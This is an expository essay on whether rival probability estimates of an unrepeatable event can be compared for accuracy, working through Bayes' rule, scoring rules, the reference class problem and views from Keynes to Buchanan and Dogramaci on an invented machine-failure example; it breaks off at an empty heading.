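# Can disagreeing probability estimates of an unrepeatable event be compared for accuracy?

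## What does a probability mean when the event can happen only once?

Forecasters, engineers and governments regularly assign probabilities to events that can happen at most once, such as a particular election result, the collapse of a bridge of a new design, or a catastrophe caused by advanced artificial intelligence. Such an event is unrepeatable if it also belongs to no agreed class of similar cases whose frequency would give its probability. Well-informed people often give very different probabilities for the same unrepeatable event, and philosophers do not agree on what these people disagree about, or even whether they disagree at all. Relationalism is the view that a probability is always a relation between a proposition and some evidence, so no event has a probability by itself. On this view, two people with different evidence may give different probabilities and both be right. Several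 opposing views, which can be grouped together as common-target accounts, hold that rival estimates are estimates of the same thing and that one can be closer to it than another.

In an invented example, engineers have built a new kind of machine and will start it only once. Ann and Ben start with the same information, and both give failure a probability of 10%. This is their prior, the probability they hold before considering a given piece of evidence. Ben then sees a test result that Ann does not. The test is positive for 80% of machines that would fail and 20% of machines that would not. Ben's result is positive, and he now has all of Ann's relevant information plus this result.

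To get his new number Ben uses Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis into the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence:

P(failure | positive) = P(positive | failure) × P(failure) ÷ P(positive)

The probability that the machine would fail and the test detects this is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The probability that the machine is sound and the test gives a false alarm is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The total probability of a positive result is therefore 0.26, and Ben's new probability of failure is 0.08 ÷ 0.26, or about 31%. After a negative result, it would have been 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.72), or about 2.7%.

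The calculation is shorter with odds. A positive result is four times as probable if the machine would fail as it is if the machine would not (0.8 against 0.2). Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by this factor of four, called the likelihood ratio, gives odds of 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4 in 13, or 31% again. Failure is still less likely than not, even after a bad result on a fairly good test, because sound machines were so much more probable at the start that a false alarm is more than twice as probable as a true one.

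Ann and Ben have both calculated their probabilities correctly. They share a prior and a rule for updating it, so their estimates differ only because of the test result. This simple case comes first because real disputes are rarely so clear-cut.

### Four readings of the two numbers

Alan Hájek's survey *Interpretations of Probability* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) distinguishes three main concepts of probability: the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis, a person's degree of confidence, and a physical feature of the world that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. The physical concept includes both frequencies and chances, but these behave so differently for one-off events that it is easier to treat them separately, which gives four readings.

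On the simplest frequency reading, the probability of failure is the proportion of actual cases, within some class, that end in failure. A coin that is tossed exactly once then has a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, however bent it is. Engineers will start the machine only once, so its own frequency of failure will be 0% or 100%, and neither Ann's number nor Ben's can match it. Some frequentists appeal instead to the frequency that would appear if the trial went on for ever. For the machine, this means imagining an endless series of first starts, although it can have only one. Hájek doubts that there is always a fact about what such a series would yield. Richard von Mises, who built his theory on infinite sequences, wrote that talk of the probability of death for a single person "has no meaning at all for us". On his view, neither Ann nor Ben is mistaken about the probability of failure,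 because neither has stated a probability. That leaves the engineer without a probability to use in deciding how far away to stand.

Credence is a person's degree of confidence in a proposition, from 0 to 1. On this reading, Ann's and Ben's numbers describe how confident they are, and each number is true if the person really is that confident. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti tied credence to betting: Ann's credence is 0.10 if ten pence is the price at which she would buy or sell a bet that pays one pound on failure. The betting test works badly for disasters. Hájek recalls a man who, at the solar eclipse of August 1999, placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended, though he could not then have collected the money. Asking Ann what price she considers fair, whether or not she would place the bet, removes some of the difficulty.

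A larger worry about credences is that they have to meet so few conditions to count as rational. Orthodox Bayesians who follow de Finetti require only that a person's credences obey the axioms of probability and that the person update them by the rule Ben used. Ann and Ben meet both requirements. So would a third person, Carla, who started at 90% for no reason and moved to 97% after the same positive test. Extreme subjectivists of this kind lack what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "an analogue of truth", a standard that would distinguish Carla's number from Ben's. Many subjectivists therefore add further constraints.

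Evidential probability is the degree to which a body of evidence supports a proposition, and it does not depend on anyone's state of mind. Ann's evidence supports failure to degree 0.10 and Ben's to degree 0.31, and this would still be true if Ben panicked and became certain of disaster. John Maynard Keynes gave an early and famous theory of this kind. In Timothy Williamson's more recent version, the probability of a hypothesis on some evidence comes from conditioning an initial distribution on that evidence. The initial distribution measures "something like the intrinsic plausibility of hypotheses prior to investigation". Williamson declines to define the notion further, and he thinks that demands for an operational definition do harm in science as well as in philosophy. Other philosophers, including James Joyce, doubt that such probabilities exist. In the machine example, this doubt applies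 to the initial 10%. Ann and Ben can use Bayes' rule to update that figure on further evidence, but someone has to explain why the initial evidence supports failure to exactly that degree.

Chance is an objective probability of a single event, fixed by the world and not by anyone's evidence. The standard example is a radium atom, which has a certain chance of decaying within a given time whatever anybody knows about it. If a hidden crack makes the machine's failure inevitable, its chance of failing is already 1, and both estimates are far below it. If the start depends on a process that is itself random, the chance may lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Philosophers disagree about what chances are and whether a deterministic world leaves room for any besides 0 and 1. Whichever view is right, 31% may be exactly the right response to Ben's evidence and still not be the chance. Williamson similarly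 observes that a proposed law of nature may be quite improbable on present evidence although its chance of being true is 1.

### Which other machines should count?

Someone who wants a firmer estimate of the probability that a new machine will fail when first started will look at how often other machines have. Suppose that 3% of all machines from this factory have failed when first started, 12% of all prototypes, and 35% of prototypes with the same kind of motor. The new machine belongs to all three groups. The records are all correct, but they don't show which rate is the probability that this machine will fail.

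The reference class problem is that an event can be placed in many classes, and its probability may depend on which one is used. Hájek illustrates this with his probability of living to 80. He belongs to the classes of males, non-smokers, and philosophy professors with two vowels in their surname, and the proportion who reach 80 presumably varies from class to class. Not every proportion is a probability, either. Hájek also puts himself in a class with the Eiffel Tower, Mount Everest and a sandcastle in Santa Monica. Half of its members are under seven feet tall, but nobody would say that his probability of being under seven feet is one half.

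Using the narrowest class with a decent record sometimes works, but two narrow classes can give different rates, with neither class contained in the other. If prototypes with this motor fail 35% of the time, prototypes from this design team fail 5% of the time, and no earlier machine had both the motor and the team, the rule gives no way to choose between the two rates. Adding more features makes this worse, because the class shrinks towards the machine itself, which has no record yet. Large datasets help with predictions about many individuals at once. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, purely statistical tools can then keep the problem of choosing a class small across the whole set, but they cannot solve it for one individual.

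Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that other interpretations of probability face versions of the frequentist's difficulty. The oldest of them, Laplace's classical interpretation, divides probability equally among the possible cases when nothing favours one over another, so it might seem to offer Ann and Ben a prior without any records. But the result depends on how the cases are described, much as the frequentist's result depends on the choice of reference class. In a well-known puzzle, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, and the question is how probable it is that the next cube has a side of at most half a foot. If all lengths are treated alike, the probability is 1/2. If all face areas are treated alike, it is 1/4, because a side of half a foot gives a face of a quarter of a square foot. If all volumes are treated alike, it is 1/8.

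Evidential probability tells Ann and Ben to use everything they know, which seems to be an advantage, but it may face a similar problem. Rudolf Carnap, who tried to build a logic of evidential support, required that the probabilities that guide a person rest on that person's total evidence. Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, treats this requirement as an analogue of the reference class problem rather than a solution to it. Intuitively, the right class is the one that all the relevant evidence picks out, but one already needs some probabilities to tell which evidence is relevant.

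Doctors face this problem with every patient, and the philosopher Jonathan Fuller proposed interpreting probabilities about individual cases in medicine as credences. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that this leaves the real difficulty of deciding which objective considerations to use. The reply seems right for the machine too. Ann may call her 10% a credence, but for it to be reasonable she still has to decide whether to give the most weight to the 3%, the 12% or the 35%.

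Ben's test has the same problem. Its rates of 80% and 20% must come from other machines, which a new kind of machine may not resemble. Ann and Ben avoid the problem only because the example assumes that both accept the prior and the test's error rates. Nothing guarantees that experts on a real unrepeatable event will agree on these numbers.

### Scoring an estimate

Whatever the two numbers mean, each can be compared with what happened. Meteorologists faced this question early because they issue forecasts every day and the public checks them. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, remarked that the verification of weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, and that one of the chief obstacles was the lack of an agreed scale of goodness. The most familiar scale is now the Brier score. For a single event, it is the squared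 difference between the estimate and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. On both scales, a lower score is better.

| Outcome | Ann, Brier | Ben, Brier | Ann, logarithmic | Ben, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine does not fail | 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
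| The machine fails | 0.81 | 0.48 | 2.30 | 1.18 |

These figures measure actual accuracy, which is how close an estimate came to what happened. Ann's estimate was more accurate if the machine runs without trouble, although Ben reasoned just as well from better evidence, and Ben's was more accurate if it fails. Both scores rank the estimates in the same order, as any sensible measure would, because the estimates lie between 0 and 1 and one is always nearer to the outcome.

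The Brier and logarithmic scores can differ sharply when an event that was given a very small probability happens. Suppose one forecaster gave failure a probability of one in a thousand and another gave it one in a million. If the failure happened, their Brier scores would be nearly the same, at 0.998 and 1.000, but their logarithmic scores would be 6.9 and 13.8. The Brier score can never exceed 1, whereas the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit and is infinite for a forecaster who gave zero probability to something that happened. The choice of score can therefore matter a good deal for rare catastrophes.

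Before the start, nobody knows which row of the table will apply. We can still calculate an estimate's expected accuracy, which is its average accuracy over the possible outcomes, weighted by someone's probabilities. The result depends on whose probabilities we use. With Ann's, her own Brier score averages 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, and Ben's averages 0.133. With Ben's, his own score averages 0.213 and Ann's averages 0.256. So each of them expects to be more accurate than the other.

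Vanity has nothing to do with it. If a person's credence is p and the estimate under assessment is x, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)²

and the right-hand side is smallest when x equals p. A measure with this feature is a proper scoring rule: a forecaster expects the best score by stating the credence she actually has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) sets out the property in general form and reviews the arguments for requiring it of any measure of accuracy. The logarithmic score is proper as well. The plain distance between estimate and outcome, without the square, is not. By that measure Ann's expected penalty for announcing x is 0.1(1 − x) + 0.9x, or 0.1 + 0.8x, and she would do best to announce that failure is impossible, which she does not believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's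 *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* gives an example that is stranger still. Of three possibilities exactly one must be true, and yet a person who gives zero to all three has a better score by plain distance, whichever is true, than a person who gives each of them a third.

By the formula, Ann expects a score of 0.09 and Ben expects 0.213. Ann's expected score is lower only because 10% is nearer to certainty than 31% is, so the difference doesn't count in her favour. Someone who has not yet seen the test result can make a fairer comparison, and the argument for preferring better evidence starts from that standpoint.

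Calibration is a different virtue, which is judged over many estimates. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 30% of the events to which she gives 30% happen, and likewise for her other estimates. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had a similar idea. He argued that if a man thinks the same way about all yellow toadstools, his confidence that one is unwholesome should in general equal the proportion that are. For a single event taken alone, only an estimate of 0 or 1 can be perfectly calibrated. Ben's 31% can therefore be called well calibrated only as part of a group of his estimates, and someone has to choose the group. It could be his estimates for machines, for new machines, or for everything to which he ever gave about 31%. Choosing a class of forecasts raises the same problem as choosing a class for the machine.

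Ann and Ben's estimates raise three questions: whether they contradict each other, whether one is better, and whether anyone could find out which. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. If "10%" describes what Ann's evidence supports and "31%" describes what Ben's supports, the two statements are compatible, like correct readings from thermometers in different rooms. An engineer deciding where to stand might still have good reason to prefer Ben's estimate. But even if Ben's estimate is better, the machine will start only once, and Ann will have the better score if it runs smoothly.

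## Do two people with different evidence and different numbers disagree?

For a relationalist, Ann's 10% and Ben's 31% can both be right, because they rest on different evidence. The classic statement of this view is in the opening chapter of John Maynard Keynes's *Treatise on Probability* (1921), which compares probability with distance. Someone who says that a village is three miles away means three miles from where she is standing, and she leaves out the starting point because her listener can supply it. Keynes thought that people use "probable" in the same way. "No proposition is in itself either probable or improbable", he wrote, and calling something probable without reference to evidence is as incomplete as saying that b "is greater than".

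In Keynes's notation, a/h = α means that knowing the premises h would justify believing the conclusion a to degree α. Ann's full claim is failure/(shared information) = 0.10, and Ben's is failure/(shared information and a positive test) = 0.31.

The comparison with distance also holds when Ann learns the test result. A village three miles from a traveller's front door is still three miles from it after she arrives. Likewise, Ann's number is now 31%, but her old information still supports failure to degree 0.10, whatever she later learns about the machine. Broad (1922), who used the distance of London to make the same point about Keynes's theory, added that a proposition can be highly probable on some data and yet be false, and that its falsity "makes no difference whatever" to its probability on those data. The outcome therefore can't refute either Ben's 31% or Ann's 10%, whether the machine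 starts smoothly or fails.

What a person knows depends on her circumstances, but Keynes held that the degree to which given premises support a conclusion is objective.

### Is the relation a logical one?

Keynes thought that the relation between evidence and conclusion belonged to logic. Peden (2021) explains this idea in *Probability and arguments* by treating probability as a feature of arguments, like validity. The argument that all cats are kind to birds, Keith is a cat, and therefore Keith is kind to birds is valid even though its first premise is false. Similarly, on Keynes's theory, a report of many cats being kind to birds in many different circumstances gives the same support to the conclusion that all cats are kind to birds, whether or not those cats were typical. The theory also implies that nothing has a probability without premises. For a Keynesian, what people call a prior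 based on no evidence is a probability relative to logical truths alone.

Rudolf Carnap, who also took the relation to be logical, tried to calculate it. Suppose that n machines out of a sample of s have failed. In a simple formal language, the probability that the next one fails is, by a formula of Carnap's that Peden reproduces,

(n + λ/k) ÷ (s + λ)

Here k is the number of categories a machine can fall into, and λ controls how heavily the initial assumption that all categories are equally probable is weighted against the sample. If 2 of 10 earlier prototypes failed and the only categories are failure and success, the formula gives 20% when λ is 0, 25% when λ is 2, and 35% when λ is 10. The records do not determine which λ to use. Frederick Benenson, a later follower of Keynes, in effect sets λ to 0, so that the probability equals the frequency in the sample. Under this rule, if the only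 earlier machine failed, the next is certain to fail, so Benenson has to add that such probabilities should guide belief only when the sample is large.

Williamson's evidential probability also relates a hypothesis to evidence, but Peden does not count the relation as a logical one. Unlike Keynes, Williamson allows unconditional probabilities, which his initial distribution supplies. Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024) report in *Belief about Probability* that there is still a dispute over whether anything more basic explains degrees of support. Eder suggests that these degrees may be the credences an ideally rational person would have on the same evidence. Williamson thinks that no such reduction works. Nevin Climenhaga agrees with Williamson, and argues that a credence is rational because the evidence supports the proposition to that degree, rather than the reverse.

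### What relationalists can still argue about

In *What is (Dis)Agreement?*, Rowbottom describes a case like Ann and Ben's. Alex thinks it is too early to be sure that the Higgs boson exists. Belinda is convinced that it does, because she has just taken part in an experiment he hasn't heard about. When she tells him the result, he becomes convinced too, and she says he was right to be doubtful before. Rowbottom calls such a disagreement superficial, because each of them would have the other's degree of confidence if they had the other's evidence. The same is true of Ann and Ben. Their evidence is also nested, meaning one of them knows everything relevant that the other knows, and more.

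The disagreement becomes more serious if Ann hears about the test result and doesn't believe it, perhaps because she thinks Ben misread the gauge. They then disagree about whether the result is correct, which someone can check by looking at the gauge.

Suppose Carla knows exactly what Ben knows but still gives failure 97% because of her arbitrary prior. Sharing everything they know would not bring their estimates together. Keynes would say that at most one of them is right, because their evidence supports failure to only one degree. So a relationalist can allow that two estimates have a common target, provided they rest on the same evidence. This is useful only if such a degree of support exists and people can judge what it is.

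### Ramsey's objection

Frank Ramsey doubted that there were any such relations. Keynes had supposed that people can perceive them, at least in some cases. Ramsey (1926) replied in *Truth and Probability*, "I do not perceive them", and he suspected that nobody else did either, since people agree so little about which relation holds between any two propositions. They do agree on the general laws for adding and multiplying probabilities. Ramsey compared this to everyone knowing the laws of geometry but no one being able to tell whether a given object was round or square.

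Ramsey added that people agree on probabilities in complicated cases but not in the simplest ones, where Keynes's logical relation should be easiest to see. Everyone gives a coin a probability of ½ of landing heads, although the evidence behind this judgment is so complicated that nobody can state it exactly. Yet no one can say how strongly "this is red" supports "that is blue". In such a case, Ramsey imagined that one proposition was all he knew and then guessed how confident he would be in the other. If everyone does this, people estimate probabilities by consulting their own actual or imagined credences, and they do not need Keynes's relation.

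Ramsey's objection does not show that the relations don't exist, since people may just perceive them poorly. Ramsey had made this point himself four years earlier in his review *Mr Keynes on Probability* (1922), where he accepted that probabilities may have numerical values that people cannot work out because their logical insight is imperfect. But he denied that every pair of propositions stands in such a relation. He thought that "my carpet is blue" has no probability given only that Napoleon was a great general.

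Buchanan and Dogramaci answer the sceptic with an example. Someone has tossed a fair coin to decide whether the next toss will use a coin with two heads or a coin with two tails. The chance that the next toss lands heads is now either 0 or 1, and people's credences could be anything, but there is clearly a sense in which the probability of heads is ½ for someone who knows only this setup. The example is persuasive, but the ½ comes from a coin known to be fair, and Ann and Ben have nothing like that behind their initial 10%. Buchanan and Dogramaci allow that evidence may not give every proposition a precise probability, and they use the example of rain in Paris in exactly 100 years. Keynes also thought that many probabilities have no numerical value, and that two probabilities can be unequal without either being greater.

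### One rational credence or several?

Even if evidence supports some credences better than others, philosophers disagree about whether a body of evidence permits only one rational credence in a proposition (uniqueness) or sometimes permits several (permissivism). Pettigrew (2021) defends a strong form of permissivism in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*. He argues that different people can rationally respond to the same evidence with a wide range of credences, and that even a single person often has several to choose from, though within a narrower range.

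One argument Pettigrew describes starts from complex evidence. Two days after the 2020 American presidential election, he and his friends were following the same counts on the same websites. Some were almost certain that Joe Biden would win, and others were much less confident. Experts on the uncounted districts expected the remaining votes to favour Biden, but they had just made several wrong predictions. The Democrats had also rarely won back the presidency after a single Republican term. If there is no privileged way to weigh these considerations, several credences may be rational.

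Very sparse evidence raises a similar problem. Pettigrew's six-year-old godson knew the names of the three candidates and almost nothing else. He could give each a one-third chance of winning. He could also divide his confidence equally between Joe winning and Joe losing, then split the half for Joe losing equally between the other two candidates, which gives ½, ¼ and ¼. Pettigrew once argued that the boy ought to give each candidate a third, but has since changed his mind.

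Pettigrew's main argument is about attitudes to risk. The philosopher William James distinguished the aim of believing truths from the aim of avoiding errors, and thought that people may reasonably weigh the two differently. Pettigrew argues that people who do so may rationally choose different priors. If they then update on the same evidence by Bayes' rule, they will usually end up with different credences.

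Defenders of uniqueness often begin by noting that it is strange to say the chance of rain at one place and time is both 10% and 25%. Buchanan and Dogramaci assume only that a fixed body of evidence never gives a proposition more than one evidential probability. This assumption is compatible with a mild permissivism, the view that the evidence supports a proposition to exactly one degree but a rational person's estimate only has to be close to that degree, because working it out exactly would be too hard.

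On this mild view, people can still make mistakes in the ordinary sense. Two engineers with the same evidence may both be reasonable, although one is further than the other from what the evidence supports. If there is no single degree of support, an estimate is mistaken only when it lies outside the permitted range. Suppose Ben's evidence permits anything from 20% to 40%. Carla's 97% is still a mistake, but if another engineer with the same evidence says 25%, neither her number nor Ben's 31% is closer to what the evidence supports. If the evidence about AI catastrophe permits everything from 1% to 90%, hardly any expert has made a mistake. The experts' estimates will still differ in actual accuracy, as those of Pettigrew's friends did once the election result was known, but nobody can use that difference to choose between them in advance.

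### Taking back an estimate

Relationalism doesn't fit easily with the way people talk. If Ann says "There's a 10% chance that it will fail" and Ben answers "No, it's 31%", he seems to be contradicting her. When Ann sees the test result, she may well say "So it wasn't 10% after all". But if her first statement was only about what her own evidence supported, neither Ben's answer nor the test result contradicts it. Buchanan and Dogramaci call this the problem of lost disagreement, and they report that Seth Yalcin and Sarah Moss have both used it against accounts that tie each person's probability claims to that person's evidence.

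Carlsmith's (2021) estimate of the risk from AI raises the same problem. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, he estimated the probability that AI systems would seek power and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He divided the argument into six claims, gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and reached an overall estimate of about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to over 10%.

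Whether the 5% was wrong depends on why Carlsmith changed it, which he does not explain in the note. If he had learned something new, Keynes would say that 5% may have been exactly what the evidence of April 2021 supported, and that the same evidence still supports it. The new evidence need not have been very strong, since moving from 5% to 10% (from odds of 1 to 19 to odds of 1 to 9) takes a likelihood ratio of only about 2.1. If he instead reconsidered the same arguments and decided that he had underrated one of them, he now thinks 5% was too low even on the evidence he had in 2021. A permissivist would add that he might have moved from one reasonable response to the same evidence to another. He had called the original estimate "highly-unstable", so new evidence was probably not the only thing that could have changed it.

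### Three accounts of probability talk

Keynes's remark that speakers leave out the starting point is a theory of what probability statements mean, of the kind philosophers of language call contextualist. On a simple version, "It will probably fail" is true if failure is probable on the evidence the speaker has when she speaks. Ann's and Ben's statements are then both true, and Ben's "No" is a misunderstanding, like hearing over the telephone that it is raining and objecting that it is dry where you are.

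Schimmelpfennig (2023), in *Probabilistic Truth, Relativism, and Objective Chance*, argues that contextualists cannot explain how people judge one another's claims. In the paper's example, Thilo has bought one of the thousand tickets in a lottery with a single winner, and he believes that his ticket has probably lost. We know that it has won. Most of us would say that Thilo is wrong, but a contextualist has to say that his belief is true, since his own evidence makes it 99.9% probable that he lost. People sometimes concede that "for all Thilo knows" he has probably lost, but Schimmelpfennig replies that this is a claim about Thilo's evidence, and so differs from what Thilo himself claims.

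A contextualist could say that the relevant evidence includes Ben's whenever he is in the conversation. That would make Ann's 10% false and Ben's "No" appropriate. But Ann wasn't talking about a test result she had never seen. An eavesdropper can also disagree with her just as Ben does, and she certainly wasn't talking about what every possible eavesdropper might know.

Relativists, most notably John MacFarlane, say that the truth of such a claim depends on the evidence of the person assessing it, who need not be the speaker. Buchanan and Dogramaci apply this to numerical probabilities. They say an assessor should start from the intrinsic plausibility of the hypothesis, update on all of her present evidence, and count a claim as true only if it matches the result. Ben should therefore call his 31% true and Ann's 10% false. Ann, who has not seen the test result, should do the opposite. Neither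 person's evidence is privileged, but no assessor can count both claims as true, so the disagreement is real. An assessor should judge her own past claims in the same way, so Ann should take back her 10% when she sees the test result.

According to Buchanan and Dogramaci, Ann's claim depends on evidence without being about evidence. They illustrate this with a comparison based on work by John Perry. Two children in different time zones both believe that it is noon, and only one is right. Whether each belief is true depends on the child's time zone, although neither child has any beliefs about time zones.

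Relativism explains retraction well, but it also lets an estimate be false very easily. On this view, if Carlsmith changed his mind because of new evidence, he should have called his 2021 estimate of 5% false in 2022, even if it was rational when he made it. Once the machine has failed, everyone who knows this should give failure a probability of 1 and call both Ann's 10% and Ben's 31% false. Calling an estimate false in this sense is therefore not much of a criticism. Relativism also doesn't give Ann and Ben a common target, because each is entitled to reject the other's number.

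Expressivists locate the conflict in the speakers' states of mind. On their view, when Ben says "It's 31% likely", he is expressing a credence of 0.31, not describing his evidence. His credence conflicts with Ann's, rather as wanting a window open conflicts with wanting it shut. Yalcin also makes the degree part of the attitude and not part of what the person believes. Moss makes it part of what the person believes, but she doesn't take this to be an ordinary proposition about evidence. As Schimmelpfennig explains her view, the content of a probabilistic belief is a set of probability spaces, each made up of some possible worlds and an assignment of probabilities to propositions about them. Ann's belief corresponds to all the spaces that give failure a probability of 0.10, and Ben's to all those that give it 0.31. No space belongs to both sets, so the two beliefs are inconsistent whatever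 evidence Ann and Ben have.

Moss supports her view with the case of two demigods who believe exactly the same propositions but have different credences about rain. She says this could happen even if they had the same evidence and agreed about which credences it supports. Buchanan and Dogramaci reply that if only one of them believes that rain is likely, they already differ in what they believe. Ann and Ben's case doesn't help decide this dispute, because both sides can say Ann and Ben have incompatible beliefs.

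Moss's account does little to help a third person choose between Ann and Ben. On her view, the belief that failure is 31% likely is true if and only if failure is 31% likely. Ben will agree that it is, and Ann will not. Schimmelpfennig wants a fuller account of truth for such beliefs. She considers a relativism based on evidential probability but rejects it because she thinks it is wrong about when a true probabilistic belief counts as knowledge. She settles on a relativism based on objective chance, which clearly departs from Keynes.

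Each of these accounts can explain some of what Ann and Ben say. Choosing between the accounts makes little practical difference here, because Ann and Ben would both put the probability of failure at 31% once they had shared what they know. None of the accounts explains why Ann should prefer a number based on Ben's evidence to her own, a question that A. J. Ayer raised against Keynes.

### When nobody can tell which way the evidence points

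Buchanan and Dogramaci also claim that having a 31% credence in failure is the same as believing that failure has an evidential probability of 31%. Lennertz's *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (2025) discusses a common objection to such views, the inscrutable evidence argument. It concerns people who know that their evidence is strong but don't know which conclusion it supports.

A simpler case shows what is new in the argument. Suppose Ben has the test report in a sealed envelope. He knows that the probability of failure will be 31% if the result is positive and 2.7% if it is negative. The probability of a positive result is 0.26, so his credence should be 0.26 × 0.31 + 0.74 × 0.027, which comes to the 10% he started with. He knows that opening the envelope will change his credence, but he is right to stay at 10% for now. This is no problem for a relationalist, because the result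 does not become part of Ben's evidence until he opens the envelope.

The argument needs a case in which the person already has all the evidence. In an example that Lennertz takes from Jason Konek and expands, Amy knows that her package has arrived if and only if the prime number 2^82,589,933 − 1 ends in 1 or 3. She knows that the number must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, but she hasn't worked out which, so her credence that the package has arrived is 50%. She also knows that what she already knows determines the last digit. The evidential probability that the package has arrived must therefore be 0 or 1, and she knows that it isn't 50%. So her credence doesn't seem to be a belief about evidential probability.

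The last digit is easy to find. The last digits of the powers of 2 repeat in the cycle 2, 4, 8, 6. Dividing 82,589,933 by 4 leaves a remainder of 1, so 2^82,589,933 ends in 2 and the prime, which is one less, ends in 1. Amy's evidence therefore showed all along that the package had arrived, although 50% was a sensible credence for someone who hadn't noticed this.

Lennertz replies that Amy can accept that the probability is 50% without believing it. Accepting something, in this sense, means relying on it for a particular purpose. People use Newton's laws to work out where a water balloon will land, even if they think the laws are not strictly true. Similarly, Amy can rely on 50% when deciding whether to ask her neighbour to fetch the package. Lennertz leaves open whether this kind of acceptance is itself a credence.

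Buchanan and Dogramaci give a different reply, using the example of a meteorologist. She knows that her data make rain either very likely or very unlikely, but she also knows that a drug has affected her ability to interpret them. They suggest that ½ may be the correct probability on her total evidence, because that evidence includes what she knows about the drug. This reply is harder to apply to Amy. In standard probability theory, a mathematical truth has probability 1 on any evidence, even though Amy hasn't done the calculation. To say that her evidence supports arrival to degree ½, a relationalist has to make the degree of support depend partly on what Amy can work out.

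Keynes accepted something like this. He wrote, in a passage that both of Ramsey's papers quote, that the probability it is rational for us to entertain "does not presume perfect logical insight". *Mr Keynes on Probability* compares Keynes to a surveyor who is afraid of getting the heights of mountains wrong, and so decides that heights are relative to surveyors' instruments. Ramsey later added that the passage contradicts the rest of Keynes's theory, in which the relation between premises and conclusion does not depend on the human mind.

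Whether degrees of support depend on human abilities matters for any estimate that rests on long, difficult arguments, as Carlsmith's does. If they don't, his 5% may have been wrong on the evidence he already had, even if nobody at the time could have shown it. If they do, two experts who have read the same material but differ in how well they can reason about it may give different numbers and both be right.

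## Is there one correct probability that rival estimates aim at?

Anyone who thinks Ann's 10% and Ben's 31% are estimates of the same thing has to say what that thing is. It could be the outcome, the chance of failure, or the credence a perfect reasoner would have if she knew everything anyone could know before the start. The choice matters because Ben's estimate can be closer to one of these and Ann's to another.

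### The outcome

The least mysterious target is the outcome, whether the machine fails or not, because it exists on every theory of probability. In *Probability as a Guide to Life*, Beebee and Papineau (1997) call the matching rule the perfect principle: the correct credence in an event is 1 if it is going to happen and 0 if it is not. Every credence in between is therefore incorrect. If the machine fails, Ben's estimate is off by 69 percentage points and Ann's by 90. Carla's is off by only 3, although she reached 97% from an arbitrary prior and her reasoning was the worst of the three.

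Beebee and Papineau reject the rule because even perfect knowledge of the present might not be enough to follow it. If a random process will determine whether the machine fails, someone who knew every law of nature and the whole present state of the universe still couldn't tell whether to say 1 or 0. A defender could reply that people can aim at a target without being able to hit it on purpose. Weather forecasters try to get close to 1 on wet days and 0 on dry ones, though they know they can seldom give either number. That reply is fair as far as scoring goes, but it doesn't explain what Ben got right by saying 31% and not 97%.

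### A chance in the world

Suppose a random process inside the machine determines whether it fails, and the chance of failure is 25%. Ben's estimate is then about 6 points from the chance and Ann's is 15. Ben's is still closer to the chance if the machine runs smoothly, although Ann will then have the better Brier score. The midpoint between their estimates is about 20%, so Ben's is closer if the chance is higher than that and Ann's is closer if it is lower.

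A chance would also give a neutral way to calculate expected accuracy. Ann and Ben each expect to be more accurate than the other when each calculates with their own probability. If the chance is 25%, Ann's expected Brier score is 0.21 and Ben's is 0.19, whatever either of them believes.

Karl Popper argued that such chances belong to physical arrangements. In one of his examples, someone repeatedly throws a loaded die that lands on six a quarter of the time, and throws a fair die once or twice during the series. Sixes make up about a quarter of the whole series, but the probability of a six with the fair die is surely a sixth. Popper concluded that the probability comes from the conditions that produce a throw, and he called it a propensity.

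D. H. Mellor developed this idea for single cases in *The Matter of Chance* (1971). Eagle (2004) explains in *Twenty-One Arguments Against Propensity Analyses of Probability* that, for Mellor, a propensity is a disposition, like fragility, but one that makes a particular division of confidence right. A fair coin tossed normally, for example, makes it right to divide one's confidence equally between heads and tails. Every toss displays the disposition completely, though an observer can't learn it from one result. The disposition depends on ordinary physical features such as the coin's symmetry, so a machine that engineers will start only once could also have a propensity to fail.

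David Lewis's Principal Principle is, roughly, that someone who knows that the chance of an event is x should have credence x in it, unless she has evidence that Lewis calls inadmissible. Evidence is admissible if it bears on the event only by bearing on its chance. Records of past weather are admissible evidence about rain tomorrow, but news from the future that people will be carrying umbrellas is not. If Ann and Ben both learned that the chance of failure was 25%, both should have credence 25% in it. Ben's test result is a fact about the past, so it should then make no difference to his credence, and it matters now only because neither of them knows the chance.

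Someone who doesn't know the chance should average the possible chances, weighting each by how probable she thinks it is. Beebee and Papineau imagine a factory machine that produces two kinds of printing device with equal probability. Device A has an 80% chance of printing "heads" and device B has a 20% chance. A person who has one of these devices and can't tell which kind should give "heads" a credence of 50%. The philosopher Wesley Salmon regarded such a credence as the best available estimate of the chance. Beebee and Papineau object that it doesn't look like a good estimate, because the chance is certainly either 20% or 80%.

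This objection does not succeed as it stands, because the best estimate can be one that is sure to be wrong. An estimate of 50% is sure to be off by 30 points, for a squared error of 0.09. A guess of 80% is right half the time and off by 60 points the other half, for an average squared error of 0.18. But Beebee and Papineau also point out that averaging needs weights. Here the weights are the equal probabilities of having an A or a B. These are not present chances, because the device is already one or the other. Salmon therefore needs another kind of probability to explain why 50% is the right average.

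### What a perfect reasoner would believe

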